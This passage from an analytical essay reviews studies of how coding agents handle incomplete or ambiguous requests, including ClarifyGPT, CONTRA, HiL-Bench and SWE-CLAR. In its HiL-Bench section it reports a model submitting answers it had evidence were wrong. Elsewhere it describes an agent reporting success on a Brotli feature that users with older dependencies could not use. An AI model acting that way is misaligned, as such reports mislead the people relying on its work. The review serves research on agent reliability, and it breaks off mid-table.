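The method's other error is harder to detect because it produces no signal. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear requests make a model's programs disagree. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Across repeated requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the developers' tests required the largest whole number.

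Richter and Papadakis used 378 short Python problems whose descriptions had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs per problem from each of three models and compared them on the problem's test inputs. A model's ten programs all behaved identically on 50–73% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of defect. They behaved identically and were wrong on 23–55% of the problems, compared with roughly 10% when the descriptions were intact.

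The study also simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT, with GPT-4.1-mini as the coder and another model, which knew the intended program, as the user. Across five sets of unclear problems, the coder wrote a wrong program without asking any questions in 11% to 49.7% of tasks. On the ambiguous Python problems, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the intact descriptions. The answers sometimes resolved a detail other than the one that made the programs wrong. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists, and the programs may then agree while still being wrong about everything else.

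This is good evidence that agreement doesn't show that a request is clear, but the highest figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary tickets, because they come from descriptions that the researchers' sources had made contradictory on purpose. On harder contest problems, removing information hardly changed how often a model was consistently wrong, so difficulty rather than a missing fact must explain many of those cases. Stronger models are also now available. Still, when Fang and colleagues ran ClarifyGPT with newer models, it found only 28.3% of the missing points on average.

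More samples help a little. If a model produces a second reading 5% of the time, ten samples have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing it. Richter and Papadakis calculate that 300 matching samples are needed for 95% confidence that the model would depart from them less than 1% of the time. For their 378 Python problems, this would cost an estimated $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar per problem. The shop could easily afford that for a function that pays out money. But even 300 samples only measure how consistently the model interprets the ticket, and it may make the same false assumption every time.

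Using different models seems more promising, since their defaults may differ. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) cites measurements on ambiguous programming tasks in which two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to decide when everyday requests, such as one for coffee shop recommendations, need clarification. It also uses a separate model to judge whether the request lacks something, because consistent answers can still rest on incomplete information.

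Different models won't help with the double refund or the second approval if they all follow the ticket, since its instructions are to retry and to pay.

Tests written by a model may not reveal that a specification leaves a point open. Mitsui made 40 small tasks that each left one point open, such as what a function for the volume of a sphere should do with a negative radius. For a radius of −2, one program raises an error and another returns a volume of −33.51. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests from the task descriptions, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that could distinguish the two readings. When a model reviewed the description, the tests and a finished program for possible departures from the user's intent, it named the open point in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the description alone for open points, it named that point in all 30 reviews, but it listed a median of seven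 points per review, and only 17.3% of all the points listed concerned the one Mitsui had left open.

### CONTRA

These results suggest listing the possible questions first and using programs to find out which ones matter. Fang and colleagues' CONTRA does this in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and proposes questions over several rounds. In each round, it makes one list after seeing the questions so far and another from the request alone. It stops when two rounds in a row add nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
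2. It writes two plausible answers to each question, such as "euros" and "cents".
3. It discards questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To discard one of the latter, it has to cite the text that answers it.
4. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output is stable if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it. The question survives only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on some input.
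5. It asks one of the surviving questions, reads the reply, and decides whether to ask another, up to a limit of five.

The fourth step addresses both of ClarifyGPT's errors. The model writes three programs for each answer, so if one has a bug, the other two outvote it and the bug can't produce a question by itself. The model also has to write programs for "cents" even if it would have chosen euros every time, so a shared default can't hide that alternative.

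Fang and colleagues tested the method with four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini) on 419 programming tasks with missing information and 80 complete ones. For each incomplete task, the benchmark supplies the questions that a coder should ask. Precision is the share of a method's questions that match one of these, and recall is the share of these that the method asks. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The averages over the four models are:

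| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume, which adds a second agent to review the first one's plan | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA is the best of the four, but it still misses 62% of the points it should ask about. Some of this loss happens after the fourth step, when the remaining questions still covered 50.2% of the missing points but the model left some of them out or reached the limit of five. Better questions improved the final programs only slightly. Compared with simply telling the model to ask or write code, CONTRA raised the share of correct programs from 56.1% to 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5.

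The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to see how much each contributes. They did this only with GPT-5-mini, the weakest performer of the four with the full method:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Without the check for relevance | 31.3% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
| Without the check for an existing answer | 26.5% | 32.4% | 29.1% |
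| Without running programs | 28.0% | 38.9% | 32.6% |
| Without choosing questions in light of earlier replies | 21.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Running the programs filters out many useless questions, but also some good ones. F1 falls further when the model stops checking whether the request already contains the answer, or stops using earlier replies to decide what to ask, than when this filter is removed. So in this experiment, careful reading contributed more than comparing programs.

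### Where the questions come from

CONTRA follows the consequences of an answer as far as the program's output. On the refund ticket, this is enough to detect the ambiguity in the unit of money, since the "euros" and "cents" programs would request different amounts. It could also be enough for the second approval. If somebody proposes that question, one group of programs pays 700 euros and the other refuses, so CONTRA keeps the question. However, the question might fail an earlier check if the model judges that the instruction to refund `amount` already answers it.

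CONTRA would probably discard the question "Does another program read the receipts?", which would have saved the shop's accounts. If the answer is no, the receipts can be worded in any way, so three programs may well print three different sentences, leaving no stable output to compare. A question about lost replies would survive only if the tests included a simulated gateway that pays and then fails to reply. The model sees the question when it writes the test inputs, so it might add such a gateway.

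Outputs can also differ in ways that matter to no one. "Should the receipt end with a full stop?" and "Is the amount in euros or cents?" both pass the fourth step. The programs show that an answer changes the output, but not how much the change matters.

The first step, proposing candidate questions, matters most to the argument against the narrow coder, because that is where the model notices what the specification leaves out. The same language model that writes the code proposes these questions, and it sees only the request. To propose "What if the gateway has paid but its reply gets lost?", it must draw on what it learned in training about how payments go wrong, which is knowledge of consequences beyond the program's interface. A coder that didn't use such knowledge could still ask about the unit, the amount above the price and the conflict between a receipt and an error. CONTRA would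 help it choose among those questions but could not supply the ones it had missed.

Fang and colleagues' main experiment provides little evidence about such questions. As Mitsui describes, several of the same researchers had made its benchmark by deleting information from contest problems, which are self-contained and don't involve other parts of an organization, such as an accounts department.

Fang and colleagues also built CONTRA into a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They asked the agent to add support for the Brotli compression format to Requests, a Python library, and it did so and reported success. But the new feature needs version 1.25 of another library, while Requests still accepts version 1.21.1. Users with older versions would therefore read in the documentation that Brotli was supported but be unable to use it. The plugin reported the mismatch after separately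 reviewing the request, the changed code and the rest of the project. Comparing ten programs written from the same four-word request would not have revealed which versions the project accepts.

### A guarantee based on past cases

Disagreement can be measured as a number, but a coder still needs a threshold for when it should ask. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this threshold using past cases whose right answers are known. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

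The model proposes four possible actions, and the researchers add a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. To decide which scores are high enough, the researchers collected 400 calibration cases and labelled the right option in each. Suppose they accept a failure rate ε of 15%. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. For each calibration case, calculate 1 minus the score of the right option. A large result means that the model rated the right option poorly.
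2. Sort the 400 results and take the 341st smallest, since 0.85 × 401 is just under 341. Call it q.
3. In a new case, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
4. If one option remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

If q is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps options that score at least 0.2. With 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks. The method guarantees that

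P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds even if the model's scores are poor. GPT-3.5 had an odd bias toward options D and E, but the method still reached its target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

Unlike a count of disagreements, this method can allow for confident mistakes. If the model often gave the right option a very low score in the calibration cases, q rises, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often. Repeated sampling didn't provide this protection in the same experiments. Ren and colleagues ran the model with 20 different prompts, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was right, so the right option got a probability of zero.

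The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the calibration cases. If a shop calibrated its coder on 400 past tickets and then changed to a gateway that treats repeated requests differently, the old tickets would no longer represent the new ones. The guarantee also depends on somebody knowing the right answers. If the shop labelled its tickets before anyone discovered the double refunds, it would mark "send the request again" as right, and the method would reproduce the mistake.

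The promise also holds only on average across all tickets. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of 5%, and 4% of its tickets concern payments. The coder could leave out the right option on every payment ticket and still keep its promise, as long as it did well on nearly everything else. The shop could calibrate payment tickets separately, but it would have to know in advance that they need it and collect enough examples.

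The fifth option helps with gaps because it lets the model report that the right action is missing without having to describe it. But the model still has to give that option a high enough score, and a coder unaware that replies can get lost has no reason to score it highly.

### What the author had in mind

Conformal prediction works when new situations resemble old ones, whereas inverse reward design treats a lack of resemblance as a reason for doubt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function, a rule that scores a robot's behaviour. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests it on grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which her rule doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the rule literally drives straight through the lava.

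The proposal is to treat the rule as evidence of what the engineer wants, and to interpret it in light of the situations she designed it for. The central assumption is that she probably chose a rule that works well in those situations:

P(stated rule | true aim, foreseen situations) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well, on average, the robot's behaviour under the stated rule would serve the true aim in the foreseen situations. The number β represents how good the engineer is at writing rules. The robot can then use Bayes' theorem to work back from the rule to the possible aims.

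Suppose a robot initially considers two aims equally likely, one with no penalty for crossing lava and one with a 100-point penalty. If the tests contain no lava, every rule serves both aims equally well, so the engineer's choice of rule is no evidence for either. The robot still considers the aims equally likely, and if it avoids large risks, it goes around the lava or asks. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava even when the engineer had given them no label for it and they had only unfamiliar sensor readings.

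The same reasoning applies to the refund ticket. Its author probably assumed that a gateway that doesn't answer hasn't paid. In that case, retrying would suit both an author who cares about double payments and one who doesn't, so the instruction to retry is no evidence that double payments are acceptable. If the two kinds of author were equally likely beforehand, the coder's uncertainty about which one wrote the ticket is still 1 bit, although the ten identical programs had an entropy of 0. A coder with even a rough idea of what shops want would assume that the author cares about double payments, and might prevent this one without asking.

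To apply the method, the coder must have some idea of what the ticket's author might want, which situations the author foresaw, and how good the author is at writing tickets. This amounts to a model of somebody's purposes, which the narrow coder is supposed to lack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare the engineer to a speaker. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

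The coder's model of the author can be fairly simple. The coder needs to know what the author considered, but not how the author will react to a question or how to influence the answer. The company could even supply this information in writing by having authors list the situations they thought about. For the refund ticket, the list might read "the gateway pays, the gateway refuses, the gateway is down" and give example amounts between 10 and 100 euros. The coder could then ask about anything at its interface that isn't on the list, such as two confirmations for one refund or a refund of 700 euros. Asking about the 700 euros could lead to the rule about a second approval. But the coder would also ask about many harmless cases that aren't listed, just as a wary robot might avoid a safe carpet.

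A coder also has a harder task than the robot, which has the lava in front of it. The coder writes the program before any reply gets lost, so it has to anticipate that situation or have the program stop and report anything unfamiliar. Neither approach would help with the accounting program. When the shop introduces its new receipts, the orders, amounts and gateway replies look the same as before. The unfamiliar receipt, which the accounting program can't read, appears only after the refund function has finished.

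## What coding agents do when the specification is incomplete

Coding agents can ask their users questions. Claude Code has a tool for this, and OpenAI's Codex has an interactive mode. Researchers can therefore remove information from a task, give the agent someone to ask, and see whether it asks.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early test, found that coding agents seldom ask about missing details unprompted. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of software problems, removing important details, and a second copy of GPT-4o, which had the full report, played the user. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than they did from the shortened reports alone. When asking was optional, the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened reports when the prompt merely allowed questions.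 When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the agent asked needlessly about 3% of the complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording.

### Three to five gaps in every task

Elfeki and colleagues built HiL-Bench to test whether agents can find several gaps during one task. They took 150 software tasks and 150 tasks in which an agent turns a question into SQL, the language of database queries. In each task, specialists removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information, which made 1,131 gaps in all. One SQL task requires a count of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define "quick". In one software task, a function has to return a fallback value when it fails, but the specification doesn't give the value.

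Each gap the specialists planted had to make a correct solution impossible without the missing answer. The answer could not appear anywhere in the files or be a common default that an experienced programmer would guess, such as three retries. The gap also had to be one that a reasonable engineer might think of. To ask about it, the agent called a tool named ask_human. Another language model compared the question with the list of planted gaps, returned the stored answer if one matched, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

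Each model had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if at least one succeeded. For comparison, the models received all the missing answers at the start.

| Model | SQL: solved with all answers | SQL: solved when it had to ask | SQL: recall | Software: solved with all answers | Software: solved when it had to ask | Software: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |
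| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |

The models could do the work, so most of the drop comes from questions they didn't ask. But the pass rates understate how well they asked, because missing a single gap is enough to fail a task. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others. It then finds all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴) and has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on SQL. The match is partly luck, since an agent that overlooks a gap once will tend to overlook it again.

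The models also failed in different ways. The software tasks had 3.6 gaps on average. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.5 questions per task, though 69% of them addressed a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task, but only 28% of them addressed one.

No model found even 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on general engineering practice, which the models have learned so well that they fill a gap with the usual solution. The SQL tasks depend more on the particular subject, which makes a gap somewhat easier to recognise. If that is right, extensive knowledge can make a gap harder to notice, much as Berry thought that experts stop noticing the assumptions they share.

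Some failures happened after the agent had noticed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong in 8 of 20 SQL runs that the researchers' grading model classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. It submitted those answers anyway, though it could have asked. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that agents searching the research literature also often went ahead without asking, even when they had recognised that a request was incomplete. GPT-5.4-Pro made a different mistake on a task about "stable economic conditions" by using a column called `economic_resilience`, which did not exist in the production database according to the notes it had been reading.

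Newer models have overtaken those in the table. On the leaderboard run by Scale AI, which made the benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra is third with 65.32. These scores aren't comparable with the pass rates above. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* examined systems from the generation in between, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each running in up-to-date agent software. It concludes that the better software had not enabled the models to judge when to ask. Tailored instructions helped, but which ones worked depended on the system.

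### The same model without the database

Elfeki and colleagues designed their gaps so that agents would discover them during the work, and they checked this on the SQL tasks. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description and the ask_human tool, but no access to the database, its documentation or the notes on business rules. Its recall fell from 63% to 11%, with the smallest drop for contradictions.

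Of these studies, this one comes closest to a programmer confined to the specification. The same model was used in both conditions, with the same general knowledge of schools, hospitals and motor racing. Using that knowledge and the text alone, it found only about one gap in nine. It needed particular facts to find most of the rest, just as the programmers of Mars Polar Lander needed one fact about the lander's legs.

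However, the size of the drop depends heavily on where the specialists put the gaps. One task asks for schools by their "overall" rating, and the database has seven rating columns with similar labels. An agent that hasn't seen the columns has no reason to suspect that "overall" is unclear. The researchers wanted gaps of this kind, so the 11% doesn't measure what share of the gaps in an ordinary ticket a careful reader could find.

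The experiment also restored only some of what a narrow coder lacks. The database and notes describe columns, definitions and business rules, but mostly not the people who will act on the result. An agent can find out that there are seven rating columns without thinking about parents who choose a school. The recovery from 11% to 63% therefore supports letting the coder look at somewhat more, but it is weaker evidence that the coder has to reason about users.

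### Rewarding questions

Elfeki and colleagues also tried to train a model to get better at asking questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them. The model, Qwen3 32B, was much smaller than those in the table. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 further tasks from each field.

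The model earned a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about. It earned nothing for solving the task.

Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all rose on the new tasks. The version trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and the version trained on software improved on SQL, though these gains were smaller. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself, rather than habits specific to databases or code.

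If some of the skill of noticing omissions carries over from one subject to another, a coder might have it without knowing much about either subject. That would favour the division of labour. It would also mean that Premise 3, that noticing depends on a model of the purpose, is too strong for at least some external gaps.

But Qwen3 32B may simply have learned to always ask a few specific questions before committing itself. Every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so this habit would improve its results in both fields even if it were no better at telling a complete ticket from an incomplete one. The tests couldn't rule this out, because the 30 new tasks in each field had gaps too. With so few tasks, each one also changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. And the model started with broad knowledge of the world, so the training may have taught it to use what it already knew.

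The reward also shows what such training leaves out. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end, or 0.55. If p is the chance that a question hits, asking raises the expected reward when

0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 0.15. The threshold is the same for every gap. In the terms of the earlier rule, p × L > c, the training fixes both the loss L and the cost c. It can make a coder readier to ask and better at finding gaps, but it gives no practice in telling a double refund from a badly worded log message. For that, somebody would have to put the size of the loss into the reward.

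### What the agents could have read in the repository

Specialists invented the gaps in HiL-Bench, but Zhou and colleagues studied 163 real requests and found an average of 4.53 naturally occurring gaps per request. The requests, 113 for bug fixes and 50 for new features, come from 31 Python and Java projects. Language models listed what each request left implicit, and two of the researchers reviewed every entry.

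The researchers then tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, each with six language models, and ran every combination twice on every task. The agents had nobody to ask, so they had to work out the missing points from the repository's code, tests and documentation. When a run failed, another model compared the run's record with the list of implicit points and a reference plan, and assigned the failure to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. Its classification matched that of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

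The agents solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. Failure to recover an implicit requirement was the main problem in 24.5–46.0% of runs, depending on the combination. For most combinations this was more common than bad code (7.4–37.4%), and planning errors were rarer still (5.5–17.8%).

How far this supports the argument against the narrow coder depends on where the missing information was. If it was in the repository, a coder could have found it without thinking about the software's users. Zhou and colleagues don't sort their categories this way, so the last column below is only an estimate.

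| Category | Implicit points per request | Can a coder recover it from the repository alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Sometimes, from tests and documentation |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | Yes for programs in the repository, no for outside ones |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Mostly |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Seldom |
| Meaning of data structures | 0.54 | Mostly |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Mostly |

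The three categories marked "mostly" account for 1.73 of the 4.53 points, or 38%. Adding interfaces would raise the share to 60% if the repository contained all the relevant programs. The refund shop's repository didn't, because the payment gateway belongs to another company. The remaining 40% concerns what somebody wanted or how an organisation works, and a repository often contains only indirect evidence of either. In the OpenRefine request about spaces in tab-separated files, existing tests might show how the program treats comma-separated files, but not whether the developers wanted to keep it that way.

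The agents did best at functional intent and worse at the points closest to the code. Codex picked up 42% of the points about code structure and 42% of those about the meaning of data structures, and Claude Code's weakest category was code structure, at 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore looks like incomplete reading, which a narrow coder could fix by reading more. But the list of implicit points draws on the developers' finished change, which the agents never saw. Some entries may record one choice among several good ones, and reading more would not reveal which one the developers had picked.

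The software around the model also affected how it failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about the same share of tasks in Codex (40.5%) as in Claude Code (39.3%). But missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code, while errors in writing and checking the code accounted for 23.9% and 7.4%. The model had the same knowledge in both, so unless the grading is at fault, how much of that knowledge an agent uses on a task depends partly on the software that runs it.

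### Asking a client before starting

*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents somebody to ask but limited when they could ask. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least 4,000 US dollars. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery from the messages between client and freelancer, and two human reviewers cross-checked them against the questions and tests.

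The procedure for each task was:

1. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and some starter files.
2. It inspects the files and questions a simulated client that has all the requirements. There is no limit on questions, and the agent decides when to stop.
3. A supervising model checks each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.
4. Contact with the client ends, and the agent writes the software. The task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test.
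5. In a separate run from the same starting point, the agent answers questions about what the client wanted. These answers can't influence the software.

Li and colleagues tried two of the nine models under three conditions:

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking | All requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

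Asking questions let GPT-5.6 Luna recover 62% of the performance it lost when it was given only the request instead of the full requirements. After asking, GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, succeeding on 67 of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second with 63, but the difference could easily be chance. Li and colleagues didn't test either of these two models with the full requirements, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-6 Astra's 33 failures resulted from missing information.

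These results look much better than HiL-Bench's. Newer models are one likely reason, and the prompt is another. The prompt lists four things for the agent to check, which are what it has to deliver, how other software will connect to it, what goes in and comes out, and what the client expects before accepting the work. It also includes a warning that the behaviour of the existing code doesn't prove what the client now wants. The agent receives this list in a phase where its only job is to ask questions, so the 49% provides little evidence about whether it would have stopped to ask during ordinary work. Li and colleagues didn't run the tasks without the list, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

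Even with the list, the agents stopped too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This was partly because the client was instructed to answer a request for the whole specification by asking which part the agent wanted to discuss first, so the agent had to know roughly what to ask about. Even when the client had explained a requirement in full, the models gave a wrong account of it in 3–6% of cases.

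Li and colleagues also let the two models in the table ask questions while writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. This is surprising, since Elfeki and colleagues found that many gaps appear only once the work has begun. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later corrections. The models' accounts of what the client wanted also got worse, which fits that explanation without proving it. These were the two cheapest models in the study, and stronger ones may do better.

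A company can't avoid the difficulty by insisting that all questions come first. In the original Upwork conversations, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came up later, when an agent on the study's schedule might have stopped asking.

### None of these agents is narrow

The gaps that agents overlooked in these studies don't confirm that a narrow coder can't notice what to hand back, because none of the agents is a narrow coder. Their models have learned from a large amount of text about customers, clerks and companies, and nothing in the experiments stopped them from using it. This is also true of models that specialise in code, such as CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, two of the eleven systems that Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested in *ClarEval*. Both were built from general language models. A model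 that used none of this knowledge on a ticket would count as narrow for that ticket, but the experiments gave the agents reasons to use it. The prompt in SWE-Clar, for example, suggests asking how the client will use the result.

Premise 3 is that noticing a gap requires a model of purposes and consequences. If an agent has such a model and still overlooks a gap, the model isn't sufficient for noticing, but it may still be necessary.

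The results count against simply letting the coder reason about users. A company that does this gives up some of the safety that made a narrow coder attractive, and it may get few good questions in return. On UnderSpecBench, agents that knew plenty about live systems were hardly more careful with them than with contained ones. The company would also have to make the coder apply what it knows, through training, instructions or the surrounding software.

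All these studies are also limited to gaps that somebody had already found. Specialists planted the gaps in HiL-Bench, and researchers created those in CONTRA's test problems by deleting details. The developers in Zhou and colleagues' projects had dealt with theirs in the finished change. The clients on Upwork had mentioned theirs to a freelancer, or had at least said enough for GPT-6 Astra to infer them. With Mars Polar Lander, however, the people who knew about the false touchdown signal didn't know that the software had a problem with it, and nobody had an answer ready.

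HiL-Bench probably excludes gaps that are very hard to think of, because its specialists had to reject any gap that no reasonable engineer would consider. The accounting program that reads the shop's receipts might well have failed that test. An agent that asked about a real gap nobody had planted would also receive the reply "irrelevant question" and lose precision, so the measured precision may be somewhat too low. The measured recall is probably higher than it would be in real projects, where some gaps are harder to think of than any on the benchmark's list.

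### An experiment with two coders

A direct test of premise 3 would compare coders that differ in little besides their knowledge of consequences. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same code and programming manuals. The broad model would also train on text about how people and companies use software, such as incident reports, accounting guides and customers' complaints. The narrow model would train on an equal amount of text about other subjects, such as mathematics and grammar. Both would first have to write equally good code from complete tickets, because otherwise a difference in their questions might only reflect a difference in skill.

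The two coders would then work on complete tickets, tickets with an internal gap and tickets with an external gap, with a person available to answer. They would do this without help, with a checklist of concrete questions, and under an obligation to submit five questions per ticket. The people who wrote the checklist would not have seen the tickets. The hypotheses predict different recall for external gaps:

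| Hypothesis | Narrow coder, no help | Narrow coder, checklist | Broad coder, no help | Broad coder, five questions required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coder needs its own model of consequences | Low | Low | High | High |
| A rule can replace the model | Low | High | High | High |
| Coders have the knowledge but don't use it to ask | Low | Low or high | Low | High |

The third hypothesis can be true together with either of the first two, so it leaves the checklist result open. If the narrow coder found many external gaps without help, premise 3 would be false. The tickets with internal gaps serve as a control, since both coders should do equally well on them. The complete tickets would show how many needless questions each coder asks, which HiL-Bench can't measure.

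To include gaps that nobody knew about, the researchers could take old tickets from a company's private records. They would choose tickets whose faults appeared only after release and use the wording from before anyone suspected a problem. The models couldn't have read about these faults in training. Experts would also have to judge the questions that match no known fault, because a few might concern gaps the company still hasn't found.

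The hardest part would be keeping the coder's knowledge narrow, because ordinary code is full of information about the world. A coder can learn from a variable called `invoice_overdue` that customers sometimes pay late, and might learn from a programmer's comment that the bank sends some files twice. Removing all such names and comments would leave code that no company writes. Researchers therefore could not observe a coder that knows nothing about consequences, but they could compare one that knows less with one that knows more, and see whether the first notices fewer omissions in the specification.

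A cheaper experiment would use one existing model and an invented setting. The ticket might concern a fictional valve whose sensor gives a brief false signal when the power comes on. Half the agents would receive a description of the valve that mentions the signal without connecting it to the ticket, and the other half would receive one of the same length that leaves the signal out. This would measure how often an agent makes the connection when it has the fact, and how often it asks about the sensor when it doesn't. But both groups would know in general what valves and sensors are for, so the experiment would test the effect of missing facts more than the effect of not understanding the domain.

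## Giving the noticing to a separate component

A company doesn't have to find out whether its coder can notice gaps if someone else checks every ticket for them first. On the refund ticket, a reviewer could ask about the unit of money, the lost reply and the second approval, write the answers into the ticket, and pass it to a coder that never thinks about customers. The argument's conclusion that the coder can't reliably notice what to hand back would still hold, but the company would no longer depend on the coder to do so. The reviewer could be a person or a machine, and researchers have built several machine reviewers from language models.

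### One agent codes, another watches

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between two agents. The main agent explores and edits the existing code. The intent agent follows the record of the main agent's actions and decides whether the task lacks something that only the user can supply. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real requests to fix or change open-source software, but with some of the information removed. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that had to both write the code and judge when to ask.

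*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, reports that an agent that couldn't ask anyone solved 54.8% of the tasks, and one that had the complete requests solved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered 94% of the performance lost to missing information, and the single agent recovered 41%.

The pair also seems to have chosen well when to ask. It asked questions on 344 of the 500 tasks. The post's figures imply that an agent unable to ask solved 44% of those tasks and 78% of the others, so the questions went mainly to tasks that the coder would otherwise have got wrong. A pair running on another model, Kimi K2.6, solved the same share overall but asked an average of 8.7 questions per task, compared with 3.1 for Claude on the tasks where it asked.

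An independent test found a much smaller benefit. When Fang and colleagues added an intent agent to GPT-5.5 on short programming problems, recall rose from 15% to 20%, but precision fell from 59% to 34%. The second agent may have helped less because it had less to read. In a large project, it can see the coder find two functions that both fit the request and pick one, whereas a short problem gives it little to read beyond the problem statement. Recall also fell sharply in HiL-Bench when an agent lost access to the database.

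Both of Edwards and Schuster's agents were broad, so their result shows that it helps to give one agent the sole job of looking for omissions. It leaves open how well this would work with a narrow coder.

### A small model that only asks

Earlier work had shown that developers can train a model to ask. According to Fang and colleagues, ClarifyCoder (2025) used artificial examples to teach code-writing models to recognise incomplete requests and ask about them. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) split the job between separate components, one that judges whether a request is clear enough and another that writes the questions.

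*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) goes further with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only asks questions. It reads a bug report and writes one batch of questions before any coding begins. A simulated user answers them from the complete report, and a separate coding agent then writes the code.

CLARITI first learned from 3,000 incomplete reports paired with suitable questions, and then from reinforcement learning on 1,000 more. The reward was the average of four scores:

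1. *Non-redundancy:* the report doesn't already answer the questions.
2. *Diversity:* the questions differ from each other and from those asked about other reports.
3. *Answerability:* the complete report contains the answers, which stands in for what a user would know.
4. *Relevance:* the questions seek the kinds of information that help a coding agent most.

A batch that failed an early stage earned nothing. To set the weights for relevance, the researchers removed different kinds of information from bug reports and recorded how often a coding agent still succeeded. Error details received the highest weight, 0.34, and references to outside documents the lowest, 0.065. The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

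They tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, always with the same coding agent:

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
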